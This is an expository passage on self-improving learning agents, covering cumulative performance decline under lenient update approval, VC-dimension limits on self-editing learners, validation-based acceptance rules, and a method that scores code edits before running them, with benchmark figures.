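Requiring strict improvement prevents a slow decline that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied in medical prediction software. If a regulator approves every update that is at most slightly worse than the last version, the losses can add up. Fifty updates that each lose 1% of performance would leave about 61% of the original performance.

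### When validation gains stop being real

An error budget controls mistakes about a given rewrite. A self-editing learner can run into a different problem if its edits keep enlarging the set of rules it can learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that changes itself only when it can prove that the change raises its immediate utility. But the agent measures utility on the limited data it has, so the proof doesn't show that the change will help with new data.

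One example is a learner that sorts numbers into two classes according to the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its utility. A polynomial of degree 99 can reproduce any labels on 100 different numbers. If the labels were coin flips, the learner could reach a perfect score on its 100 examples but be right only half the time on new ones.

The VC dimension of a family of rules measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. Wang, Dorchen and Jin consider all the rules that the agent could reach through its own edits. They prove that the agent keeps its general ability to learn from a limited number of examples if and only if this collection has a bounded VC dimension. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because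 an endless series of one-rule families could together fit any labels.

One proposal is for an agent to accept an edit only if it passes two checks. The edit must improve the score on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new family of rules must stay below a limit on flexibility that depends on the amount of training data. Under the proposal's assumptions, each accepted edit then reduces the true error with high probability. One of these assumptions is that all examples come independently from the same fixed distribution. This doesn't hold for a robot that drains depots and wears out its gearbox, because its own actions change the distribution.

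### Scoring edits before running them

All these methods run a new version to evaluate it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) instead predict how good an edit will be from its text. A language model converts the edit into a list of 1,536 numbers, which a random projection reduces to eight. A linear formula combines these eight with the parent's success rate into a score. To fit the formula, the system makes 96 edits and tests each one four times on 16 tasks. In each of the 24 steps that follow, it generates eight edits, calculates their scores and runs only the highest-scoring one.

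The table compares this method with Huxley-Gödel selection at the same total number of tests. The figures are averages over twelve runs, on tasks not used in the search. HumanEval+ is a set of short programming problems.

| Model and tasks | Starting program | Huxley-Gödel selection | Scoring before running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
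| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

The new method has the highest average in every row, but the differences are small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it leads Huxley-Gödel selection by 1.9 points (95% interval −0.9 to 4.7). The evidence that the text of the edit helps is stronger, because a formula that used only the parent's success rate scored 2.8 points lower in the same setting (interval 0.7 to 5.0).

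The predictions were weak, with a rank correlation between predicted and measured scores of 0.18 to 0.34. At a correlation of 0.25, choosing the highest-predicted of eight options gives about a quarter of the gain that perfect predictions would give.

Fitting the formula also takes many tests. On HumanEval+, the 96 edits took up 6,144 of the 8,496 tests in each run. If a robot needed an hour for each test, it would spend more than 60% of a 10,000-hour life testing these edits before it could use the formula to choose one.
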